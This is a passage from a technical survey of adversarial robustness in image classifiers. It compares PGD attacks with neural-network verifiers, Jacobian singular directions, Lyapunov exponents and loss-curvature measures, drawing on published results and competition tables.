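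The line below an undecided ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient steps to choose the slopes that give the tightest bound. So a verifier can also run a gradient search, but stopping it early loosens the bound without making it wrong.

If the bound is still too loose, branch and bound splits an undecided unit into its on and off cases and bounds each separately. It drops every case it proves safe and splits the others again. β-CROWN builds the condition that defines each case, such as a + b ≥ 0, into the bound. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor and won the 2026 competition. With unlimited time, splitting would decide every input for any ReLU network, but in practice a time limit leaves some undecided.

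### Measured gaps between attack and proof

Carlini and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and selected ten images, each with nine possible wrong labels. For each of the 90 pairs of image and wrong label, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the nearest failure, and then used a verifier called Reluplex to search for a closer one. By repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, they found the minimum to within 0.001.

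For the ordinarily trained network, the verifier finished on 38 pairs. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the proven minimum. For a version trained on adversarial inputs, the verifier finished on 81 pairs, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. The attack was within about 12% of the minimum on average for both networks, but on individual pairs the true minimum was often 30% or 40% closer. Starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much, but starting it a small step towards the proven minimum did. The attack could therefore reach the nearer failure but had initially moved away from it.

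The unfinished pairs weaken this result. The 38 solved pairs had an average attack distance of 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90, so the verifier mostly finished where adversarial inputs were close, and the gap for the other 52 is unknown. The proofs do support adversarial training. On 35 pairs solved for both networks, it increased the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can reduce that factor.

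Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact answers for all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows four networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. Each was trained to minimise a proven upper bound on the loss at the budget shown. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, counts only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certified bound | Failures that PGD missed |
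|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 43% |

PGD missed about one vulnerable image in nine at a budget of 0.1 and nearly half at 0.4, even though none of these networks was built to hide its gradients. The error in robust accuracy at 0.1 still looks negligible because few images are vulnerable at that budget.

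PGD nearly always succeeded on images whose nearest failure was very close, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that fewer starting points lead PGD to a failure when the nearest one is almost as far away as the budget allows. For this analysis they ran PGD from a single random start per image, so restarts would probably recover some of the misses. They also warn that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have as many failures as possible just inside the budget.

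In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran SuperSimple alongside the specialised tools. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that tries PGD and then CROWN's quick bounds. The table compares how many failures SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found.

| Test set | Failures found by SuperSimple | Failures found by α,β-CROWN | Cases α,β-CROWN left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers (180 cases) | 126 | 127 | 28 |
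| CIFAR100 residual networks (200) | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Networks trained for certification (60) | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Malware classifiers (150) | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (186) | 38 | 47 | 0 |

On the four sets of classifiers, PGD found 199 failures and the winning verifier found 200. This comparison somewhat overstates PGD's performance, because the creators of the CIFAR100 set deliberately kept some images with adversarial inputs, and an undecided case may contain a failure that both tools missed. But on the malware classifiers, every case was decided and PGD found every failure.

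SuperSimple did worse on the smallest networks in the table, the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden units. It missed 9 of their 47 failures. The properties of these networks cover wide ranges of flight situations rather than small balls around one input. So a small network does not guarantee a small gap, and the size of the region searched may matter more.

### Which networks can verifiers check now?

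*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams in 2025, and the competition grew to 11 in 2026. Its CIFAR100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and α,β-CROWN decided 80% of those cases within 100 seconds each. The largest network has 138 million weights but only 18 properties, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel. Vision transformers are harder to bound. The ones that classify CIFAR10 images have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and they are tested with a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. The networks in an image-generation test set, which also includes vision transformers, have 500,000 to 68 million weights, but only five input numbers vary.

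Certifying a whole test set is harder than deciding selected cases. One of the 2026 test sets comes from six image classifiers that its creator trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network and budget (0-to-255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, budget 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
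| CIFAR10, budget 2, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR10, budget 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, budget 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The wider CIFAR10 network has lower certified accuracy at a budget of 2, but its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be the more robust of the two. At a budget of 8, the certified figure of 35.49% is about half of the 71.07% accuracy that the best network in RobustBench's preserved table keeps under attack. We can't tell how much of that difference is real robustness and how much is failures that AutoAttack missed, because the two networks and their training differ.

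The proofs also depend on the verifiers being correct. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some disagreements come from rounding, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. One test set includes hidden failures that PGD is unlikely to find, to catch verifiers that claim false proofs.

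### Does a small gap on small networks carry over to large ones?

Carlini and colleagues interpret their 12% gap as support for Mądry's conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD, at least on the data they considered. They also argue that a defence that fails on large images will probably fail on small ones, so a proof on a small network raises confidence in the method elsewhere. This is reasonable evidence about a training method, but much weaker evidence about how many failures PGD misses on a particular large network.

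The measured gaps vary even among small networks, from 11% to 43% of failures for a single design. They also come from networks that a verifier could finish checking, often because training had left few units undecided. A large network with ordinary or PGD training has many more undecided units, and nobody has an exact answer for it. PGD can miss nearly every failure, as it did on the defences with masked gradients in the previous section. It seems fair to trust a well-tuned PGD search more on a large network if smaller networks with the same training and budget show a small gap, but this extrapolation gives no guarantee.

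### Estimating the bound instead of proving it

CLEVER is an attempt to estimate a safe distance for networks that are too large to verify. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, set out its formula. Let g be the correct class's score minus that of a chosen wrong class, and let L be the largest size of g's gradient anywhere within a radius R of the input. L is called the local Lipschitz constant, and it limits how fast g can fall. The wrong class therefore can't overtake the correct one within the distance

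$$r = \min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right).$$

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the two-unit network, this sum is 2 wherever at least one unit is on. Since g is 2.5 at the original input, r is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which is exactly right.

For a large network, nobody knows L. CLEVER estimates the maximum gradient size by computing the gradient at many random points and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values. On DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, the average ℓ2 score for the runner-up class was 0.142, while Carlini and Wagner's attack found failures at an average distance of 0.206. On a 7-layer CIFAR10 network, the figures were 0.024 and 0.101. If the scores were true lower bounds, the attack's average distance would be at most about 1.5 times the average distance to the nearest failure for DenseNet, and about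 4 times for the smaller network.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the sampling misses the steepest points, the estimate of L is too low and the safe distance comes out too large. In his example, a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER treats it as constant and gives it a high score.

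The formula assumes that the function has no jumps, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that a random sample lands on one as small as he likes. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect.

Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can apply BPDA and compute the gradient as if the staircase left its input unchanged. The researchers tested this on DenseNet with two transformations of the images. The runner-up score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 when they reduced colours to 3 bits and to 0.115 when they used JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. They also compute gradients from the network's outputs before softmax, which avoids one common cause of gradients rounding to zero.

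This fixes the staircase example, but the score is still an estimate from samples. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. His remaining concern is that a user who doesn't know something has flattened the gradients will get a high score from CLEVER without any warning.

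## Which sensitive directions does the search find, and which does it leave out?

A certified bound limits how badly a network can perform in the ε-ball, but it doesn't show which changes to the input matter most. PGD does return a direction, its final perturbation, and an engineer deciding which inputs to measure precisely might take it for the most sensitive one. Roth and colleagues worked out when this is correct. Their conditions exclude cross-entropy, the usual loss, and even when they are met, each run finds only one direction.

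### When the search is a power method

Suppose the network is linear throughout the ball, so that f(x+δ) − f(x) = Jδ with the same J everywhere. Suppose also that the attacker ignores the label and just tries to change the scores as much as possible. The loss is then ‖Jδ‖₂, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta \|J\delta\|_2 = \frac{J^\top J\delta}{\|J\delta\|_2}.$$

A forward pass gives Jδ, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. If the step size is enormous, the old δ contributes almost nothing to the new point, and projection onto the ℓ2 ball leaves

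$$\delta_{k+1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{J^\top J\,\delta_k}{\|J^\top J\,\delta_k\|_2}.$$

This is the power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's largest singular value. We can write δ as a sum of the singular directions v₁, v₂, … with coefficients c₁, c₂, …. Multiplying by J and then by Jᵀ scales each coefficient cᵢ by σᵢ², where σᵢ is the singular value for vᵢ. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio c₂/c₁ by (σ₂/σ₁)², until δ lies almost entirely along v₁.

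For network A, the toy network from the first section, JᵀJ has 25 on the diagonal and 20 off it. A search that starts along (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.8) and then to about (1, 0.98), approaching the most stretched direction, (1, 1). The search needs a random start because the loss ‖Jδ‖₂ has no defined gradient at the original input, where δ is zero.

Roth and colleagues prove a more general result under three conditions:

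- No ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the ball, so J is constant.
- The step size tends to infinity.
- The loss is the norm of the difference between the clean and the perturbed scores.

The budget and the score change can each be measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. With any of these choices, training on the inputs the search finds is equivalent to penalising the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause at each input, provided the same iteration computes that change.

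The theorem shows that the two procedures take the same steps, but not that those steps reach the largest response. When the budget and the response are both measured in ℓ2, they do reach it from almost any start. With an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 response, finding the maximum is NP-hard, and the iteration can stop at a corner where the response is smaller. In network A with a budget of 0.1, the update becomes δ ← 0.1 sign(JᵀJδ). At (0.1, −0.1), JᵀJδ is (0.5, −0.5), which has the same signs as δ, so the search stays there with a response of 0.32. At (0.1, 0.1) the response is 0.95. About 10% of random starts end at (0.1, −0.1) or its opposite, (−0.1, 0.1), even though the network is linear.

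### Cross-entropy follows one mixture of the rows

In matrix form, the cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein wrote out term by term is

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top u, \qquad u_i = p_i \ \text{for } i \ne y, \qquad u_y = p_y - 1.$$

This is a weighted sum of the rows of J, and the weights depend only on the current probabilities. In the power method, the weights are the score changes Jδ, so whatever J stretches most gets more weight in the next round. The repeated rounds find the right weights. If those weights were already known, as Roth and colleagues point out, a single backward pass would be enough to compute the top singular direction.

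With two classes, u is always a multiple of (−1, 1), so every gradient in network A points along (1, 5). An ℓ2 search goes straight to the edge of the ball in that direction, however many steps it takes, and never turns towards (1, 1), the most stretched direction. A perturbation of length 0.1 along (1, 5) moves the scores by 0.57 and closes the gap between them by 0.51. A perturbation of the same length along (1, 1) would move the scores further, by 0.67, but close the gap by only 0.42.

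The two directions can be much further apart than this. The entries of u sum to zero, because raising all the scores equally leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Take a network with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest singular value is about 14.2, and the corresponding direction consists almost entirely of the first input number. But increasing that number raises both scores by the same amount, so a cross-entropy attack changes only the second input number. The attack direction and the top singular direction are about 87° apart.

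With more than two classes, u can change during the search as different wrong classes gain probability, and this can turn the direction. In a targeted attack on a very confident softmax, u approaches a vector with 1 for the target class, −1 for the class the network currently predicts and 0 elsewhere. The search then follows the difference between those two classes' rows of J.

Real attacks seem to resemble the power method more than the last example suggests. Roth and colleagues computed all the singular directions of a seven-layer network at 200 CIFAR10 test images and compared them with the perturbations from a ten-step attack. The perturbations lined up strongly with the top directions and less with each lower one, after both ordinary and adversarial training. They did not line up with the singular directions of a random network.

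This is good evidence that attacks favour strongly amplified directions, though a perturbation can favour them and still lie mostly in other directions. For example, if the cosine of its angle with v₁ is 0.5, 75% of its squared length is in directions orthogonal to v₁. The researchers also used the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, which includes sensitivity that may not affect the scores.

### Two networks with the same worst response

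Suppose all the conditions for the power method hold and the budget is measured in ℓ2. Networks C and D each take three input numbers. C has singular values 10, 9 and 1, and D has 10, 1 and 1. The largest response to a perturbation of length ε is 10ε in both networks, so a perfect search returns the same number for each.

Random perturbations tell them apart. A random direction in n dimensions puts an equal share of its squared length, ε²/n on average, along each singular direction. The root-mean-square response is therefore

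$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}{n}}.$$

The square root of the sum of the squared singular values is the Frobenius norm of J. (The paper by Roth and colleagues describes it as the sum of the singular values, which is a slip.)

The lower half of the table follows a power iteration that starts with equal amounts of all three singular directions.

| | Network C (10, 9, 1) | Network D (10, 1, 1) |
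|---|---|---|
| Largest response | 10ε | 10ε |
| Root-mean-square response | 7.8ε | 5.8ε |
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Response after 1 round | 9.6ε | 10.0ε |
| Angle from v₁ after 1 round | 39° | 0.8° |
| Angle from v₁ after 10 rounds | 7° | practically 0° |

In network C, the ratio of the v₂ component to the v₁ component is multiplied by (9/10)² = 0.81 each round, and the search takes 20 rounds to get within 1° of v₁. In network D, the factor is (1/10)² = 0.01, and one round is enough.

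After one round in network C, the response is within 4% of its maximum, but the perturbation is still 39° from v₁. Someone watching only the loss would stop there and get a perturbation that mixes the two sensitive directions. The mixture also depends on the starting perturbation. If that contains nine times as much v₂ as v₁, the perturbation is still 48° from v₁ after ten rounds, with a response of 9.5ε.

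This slowness can be useful if the user reports more than the best loss. When several short runs end in different directions with nearly equal responses, the network probably has more than one strongly sensitive direction, and the rate at which a run turns gives an estimate of σ₂/σ₁.

Ordinary step sizes make the search slower still. Near v₁, an ℓ2 step of length α multiplies the ratio c₂/c₁ by

$$\frac{1 + (\alpha/\varepsilon)(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2}{1 + \alpha/\varepsilon}.$$

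With α = ε/4, this factor is 0.96 for network C and 0.80 for network D. After 20 steps, the ratio falls to nearly half its original value in C and to about 1% in D. Standard PGD settings may therefore fail to isolate the top direction when the second one is nearly as strong.

Real inputs have many more than three dimensions. A classifier of handwritten digits takes 784 numbers as input and produces ten scores, so its J has at most ten non-zero singular values. If C and D kept their three singular values but had 784 inputs, their root-mean-square responses would drop to 0.48ε and 0.36ε. The worst direction would then have more than 20 times the effect of typical noise in both networks, and we would have to measure the response to noise quite precisely to tell the networks apart.

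### How many directions can break the network?

One can find the other directions by computing the whole Jacobian and decomposing it, or by repeating the power iteration while subtracting the part of δ that lies along any direction already found. Both methods describe how the scores respond near x. A different approach is to count the perturbations that change the network's answer.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, cite a 2017 observation by Tramèr and colleagues that, on MNIST, adversarial perturbations fill a connected subspace with tens of dimensions. A linear classifier with two classes can produce a similar count although only one direction affects its answer, so the count doesn't establish that a network has tens of sensitive directions.

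Let the distance from the input to the decision boundary be r, and let the ℓ2 budget be ε. We can choose k perpendicular perturbations of length ε that all lean equally towards the boundary, and each then moves ε/√k in that direction. All of them reach the boundary as long as

$$k \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^2.$$

If the budget is five times the distance to the boundary, 25 perpendicular perturbations can all reach it, because each has a component along the same sensitive direction. Counting them mostly measures how large the budget is compared with the distance to the nearest failure. It does not give the number of large singular values.

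One can also ask which directions affect many inputs at once. A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes the network fail on many different images. Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose 2018 work Panahi and colleagues list among studies of Jacobian singular directions, used singular vectors to construct such perturbations. If we stack the Jacobians J₁, …, J_N of N images into one tall matrix, its top singular direction maximises

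$$\|J_1\delta\|_2^2 + \dots + \|J_N\delta\|_2^2.$$

The top direction of the stacked matrix need not be the top direction for any one image. Suppose the network amplifies changes to inputs 1, 2 and 3 by factors of 10, 0 and 8 at the first image, and by 0, 10 and 8 at the second. The squared factors add up to 100, 100 and 128, so the stacked matrix gives input 3. A search on either image alone would choose an input that has no effect on the other image. The stacked matrix also does not use labels, so a large total change in scores may not cause any errors.

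### Removing a subspace from successful attacks

Johnson and Rim look for the sensitive subspace without computing any input gradients. A ReLU layer with input z outputs (z + |z|)/2. Taking absolute values changes the signs of some entries but leaves the length of z unchanged, so at that particular z, a mirror reflection has the same effect. Mathematicians call this a Householder reflection. It lets us write the layer as

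$$\max(0, z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z, \qquad v = \frac{z - |z|}{\big\|z - |z|\big\|_2}.$$

For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1), and subtracting the part of z along v leaves (3, 0), which is the ReLU's output. For each ReLU layer, the method maps the part that the layer removed back to the input by multiplying it by the transposed weights of the earlier layers, ignoring their ReLUs. This gives one input direction per layer.

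These directions differ from the singular directions of J. If z = (3, −4, −3), small changes to the two negative entries don't affect the real layer's output. The reflection formula, with v = (0, −0.8, −0.6), removes only one combination of those changes and keeps the perpendicular one. The formula gives the correct output at z but the wrong derivative, so the case for these directions has to be experimental.

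Johnson and Rim tested the directions on an MNIST classifier with 99.48% accuracy. After they rewrote its pooling layers as ReLU layers, the method gave seven directions out of 784. AutoAttack, limited to perturbations of at most a tenth of the image's ℓ2 length, caused errors on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the subspace spanned by the seven directions lowered the success rate to 9.20%. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.42%, the median of five trials.

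About two thirds of the successful attacks therefore depended on those seven dimensions. But the random subspace is a weak control, because it contains on average only 7/784, or 0.9%, of a perturbation's squared length, so removing it hardly shortens the perturbation. Removing any subspace that contained the main attack direction would presumably stop far more attacks, even if that subspace were spanned by the input gradient alone. A more demanding control would remove the top seven singular directions of J, or shorten each perturbation as much as removing the original seven dimensions does, without changing its direction. Since J has at most ten non-zero singular values here, we should expect a low-dimensional subspace to matter wherever the network is close to linear.

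The seven directions were much less effective as attacks on their own. Johnson and Rim moved each image both ways along every direction, at six distances from half the budget to three times the budget, and caused errors on 7.79% of images. Random directions caused errors on 1.88%. At exactly the budget, the Householder directions caused errors on just 0.64% of images, compared with 28.01% for AutoAttack. So the subspace contains much of what the attacks use, but an attack still has to find the combinations of directions within it that cause errors.

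The choice of attack also affects which directions such a study can detect. Plain PGD with 20 runs of 1,000 steps succeeded on only 9.79% of images at the same budget, so a map of sensitive directions based on those perturbations would have used about a third as many failures.

### Lyapunov exponents: growth per layer

Another way to describe all the directions comes from the study of chaotic systems, where researchers measure how fast two nearby starting points move apart. In a network, the layers take the place of time steps. If J is the Jacobian after K layers and σᵢ are its singular values, the finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

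$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln \sigma_i.$$

A positive exponent means that small perturbations grow along its direction, and a negative one means that they shrink. A singular value of 10 after five layers gives an exponent of 0.46, or growth by a factor of 1.58 per layer. The same singular value after 20 layers gives an exponent of 0.12, or growth by a factor of 1.12 per layer. The exponents contain the same information as the singular values but allow a fairer comparison between networks of different depth. At equal depth, networks C and D have the same top exponent and differ only in their second exponent.

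*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) summarises work by Storm and colleagues, who mapped the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent over the input space of ordinary feedforward networks. High exponents formed ridges along the decision boundaries. In sufficiently wide networks, though, the exponents were positive everywhere. The last layer of these networks could separate the classes almost on its own, and the earlier weights hardly mattered.

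Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two networks of different designs to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. In both, the state changes continuously instead of jumping from layer to layer. Each network's top exponent formed a ridge that closely followed the learned decision boundary. On the ridge, the second exponent was positive in one network, so perturbations grew in every direction. It was negative in the other, where perturbations grew across the boundary but shrank along it. A search that returns only the most amplified direction cannot reveal this difference.

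Kuehn and Wöhrer trained a network with a penalty on large exponents over its whole depth. The exponents fell by nearly the same amount everywhere, but the network's predictions hardly changed because the final linear layer, which the exponents don't cover, had compensated. A low exponent inside a network is therefore poor evidence that its predictions are stable.

Not every decision boundary shows up as a ridge. Panahi and colleagues prove this for three round, equally spaced Gaussian classes, with exponents measured at the output probabilities. On the boundary between two classes, the most amplified direction always points straight across. But where both of those classes have a probability below about 0.379, the third class still has a substantial probability, and the top exponent is lower on the boundary than just beside it, so looking only for ridges would miss that part of the boundary.

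The same group gives an example in which a hidden layer amplifies a small change but the final score does not. The layer has two units, and the score uses only one of them. The layer stretches a small change by at most 1.01 on the decision boundary and by at most 2.04 one unit away. Over the same distance, the stretch in the unit that the score uses falls from 1 to 0.42. A search on the hidden layer would therefore find the second point about twice as sensitive as the first, even though a search on the score would find it less than half as sensitive.

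Attacks may also do damage inside a network without strong amplification. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on models that describe images tend to push intermediate representations towards the weakest singular directions of individual layers, where the layer loses most of the information.

### Costs, and what changes inside the ball

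The methods differ in how much computation they need and in what they leave out.

| Method | Computation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration at x | One forward and one backward pass per round | All but the top direction |
| Full Jacobian of the scores | One backward pass per score, then a decomposition | Changes in J away from x |
| Stacked Jacobians of N images | N forward and N backward passes per round | Directions that matter for only a few images |
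| Householder directions | One forward pass and a multiplication back through the weights for each layer | The label, and changes in the reflections away from x |
| Lyapunov exponents of a hidden layer | Its full Jacobian, then a decomposition | Whether later layers use the growth |

Computing the full Jacobian of the scores takes ten backward passes for a ten-class network, fewer than many PGD runs use. For ImageNet it takes 1,000, and a hidden layer may have even more outputs. Roth and colleagues found that changing one input value at a time was numerically unstable, so they sent many slightly perturbed copies of the image through the network, with every ReLU held in its original state, and extracted the Jacobian by fitting a linear regression to the results.

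All five methods measure the network's response at the original inputs. Kuehn and Wöhrer explicitly write the top exponent as a limit as the perturbation's size goes to zero. In ordinary networks, J changes within a finite perturbation budget. Roth and colleagues found that J's largest singular value in a normally trained network rose as they moved away from the image, in random as well as adversarial directions.

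Johnson and Rim show how a single ReLU changes J. J gains a matrix of the form cbᵀ when the unit switches on and loses it when the unit switches off, where b is the input direction the unit responds to and c is the unit's effect on the scores. A direction that has no effect at x can therefore become the most important one farther from x.

Suppose a perturbation (a, b) closes the score gap by

$$10a + \max(0,\; 50b - 5),$$

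with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. At the original input the derivatives are 10 and 0, so every method that looks only there reports that b is irrelevant and that the gap can close by at most 2. In fact the unit switches on when b passes 0.1, and at (0.2, 0.2) the gap closes by 7.

PGD can find this because it computes gradients at other points in the ball. If a run starts with b above 0.1, the derivative with respect to b is 50, and PGD raises b to the limit. This happens for a quarter of random starts, so at least one of ten starts finds the larger response about 94% of the time. In the other runs that derivative is zero, so b never changes and the response stops at 2.

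A successful run does not show which input number was responsible, because the sign step has moved both by the full 0.2. Resetting each number to zero in turn shows that b contributed more. The gap still closes by 5 when only a is reset, but by only 2 when only b is reset.

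## Does the path of the attack show how curved the loss is?

A PGD run computes gradients at a series of points inside the ε-ball, and if those gradients differ, the loss is curved between the points. The run therefore measures some curvature, but only along the path it takes.

### Curvature as the second-order term

FGSM relies on the linear approximation of the loss. The next term in the expansion describes how the loss bends:

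$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as the j-th component of the input changes. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards.

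At the worst perturbation for network A, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss from 0.64 to 0.78, close to the true 0.80. The curvature lies entirely along (1, 5), the direction of the gradient, so the gradient grows during the search but keeps the same direction. FGSM therefore finds the worst perturbation even though the loss is curved. Curvature makes a one-step attack miss the worst perturbation only when it changes the signs of the derivatives.

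Two successive points on a path reveal how H acts on the step between them:

$$g_{k+1} - g_k \approx H\,(x_{k+1} - x_k).$$

In the earlier two-variable example, the first two steps are enough to recover both eigenvalues, −3 and 3. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 input values, so a 20-step run measures the effect of H on at most 20 of that many independent directions.

### What a gap between one step and many steps indicates

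If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, FGSM finds the largest loss in one step, and PGD can't improve on it. A large gap between the two attacks therefore suggests that the gradient changes direction along the way. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared FGSM and PGD on a CIFAR10 network before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

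| Accuracy under attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap from about 38 points to 4. The fine-tuned network is harder to fool, but a simple attack finds most of its failures.

Rounding error can also produce a gap between FGSM and PGD. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) attacked ordinary networks whose loss was often so close to zero that rounding spoiled the gradient. On one network for Tiny ImageNet, FGSM left 19.8% of images correctly classified and PGD left 2.0%. Lee and Chandrakasan then attacked the surviving images again, this time targeting the second most likely class, which keeps the loss well above zero. Accuracy fell to 3.4% under FGSM and 0.4% under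 PGD. Part of this drop may come from attacking the images twice, but most of the original 18-point gap was probably not due to a curved decision boundary.

Equal results are even harder to interpret. They may mean that the loss is nearly linear, or that both searches failed. In the earlier example of a ReLU that switches on only when b passes 0.1, FGSM and an iterative search from the original input both reduce the score gap by 2, although another perturbation would reduce it by 7. Neither search reaches the point where the loss bends. Equal results are no more informative when both attacks reduce accuracy to zero, because accuracy doesn't measure how far the loss rose after the network misclassified each image.

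### Measuring the bend directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature without running an attack. For a direction z, they compared the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero at almost every point, and the scores bend only where units switch on or off. The distance h can't be too small, because a tiny h would usually miss those places.

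The group computed the eigenvalues of H at 100 test images. Only a few were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial images greatly reduced them. To explain why this should help, the researchers derived limits on the ℓ2 distance r to the nearest failure, assuming that the second-order formula holds exactly. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed positive) and u its direction. Then

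$$\frac{2c}{a+\sqrt{a^2+2c\nu}} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{2c}{b+\sqrt{b^2+2c\nu}}, \qquad a = \|g\|_2,\quad b = |g\cdot u|.$$

Both limits shrink as ν grows, so for a given gradient and starting loss, the nearest failure is closer when the loss curves upward more. In network A, g points along u and the two limits coincide at 0.201. The true distance is 0.196. Dividing c by the length of the gradient ignores curvature and gives 0.277.

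On CIFAR10, the average cosine between the gradient g and the high-curvature direction u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A gradient attack therefore tends to start in a direction where the loss curves strongly, so the curvature along its early steps is likely to be higher than in a typical direction.

The researchers then tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Their method, CURE, fine-tunes a network without adversarial images, penalising the change in gradient along the direction of the gradient's sign. It raised a large CIFAR10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the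 result. Penalising curvature produced most of the benefit of adversarial training. However, a network can also reduce this penalty by making all its gradients smaller, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robustness came from lower curvature or smaller gradients.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measured the worst error of the linear formula anywhere in the ball:

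$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|.$$

The loss at any point in the ball then satisfies

$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

This bound guarantees robustness only if the loss has a small slope as well as low curvature. A linear loss with a steep slope is still easy to raise, which helps reconcile the benefit of linearity with the older theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

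Qin and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network with different numbers of PGD steps at a budget of 8, and measured its accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 46.1% |

An error of 10 is very large for cross-entropy, because a rise of 10 divides the probability of the correct class by about 22,000. Going from two steps to four removed nearly all of this error, and further steps made little difference to accuracy.

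The group also trained networks to keep γ small. With two search steps per training image, penalising γ alone gave 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR10, while two-step adversarial training gave zero. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 and an added penalty on the slope, their method reached 47.0% on 1,000 test images after 7 hours of training. Adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours on the same hardware and reached 39.7%. At a budget of 16, though, networks trained with either method classified only about 6% of images correctly.

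Calculating γ exactly is as hard as finding the largest loss. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of PGD. If PGD misses the maximum, the estimate is too low and the loss looks more linear than it is.

### Catastrophic overfitting

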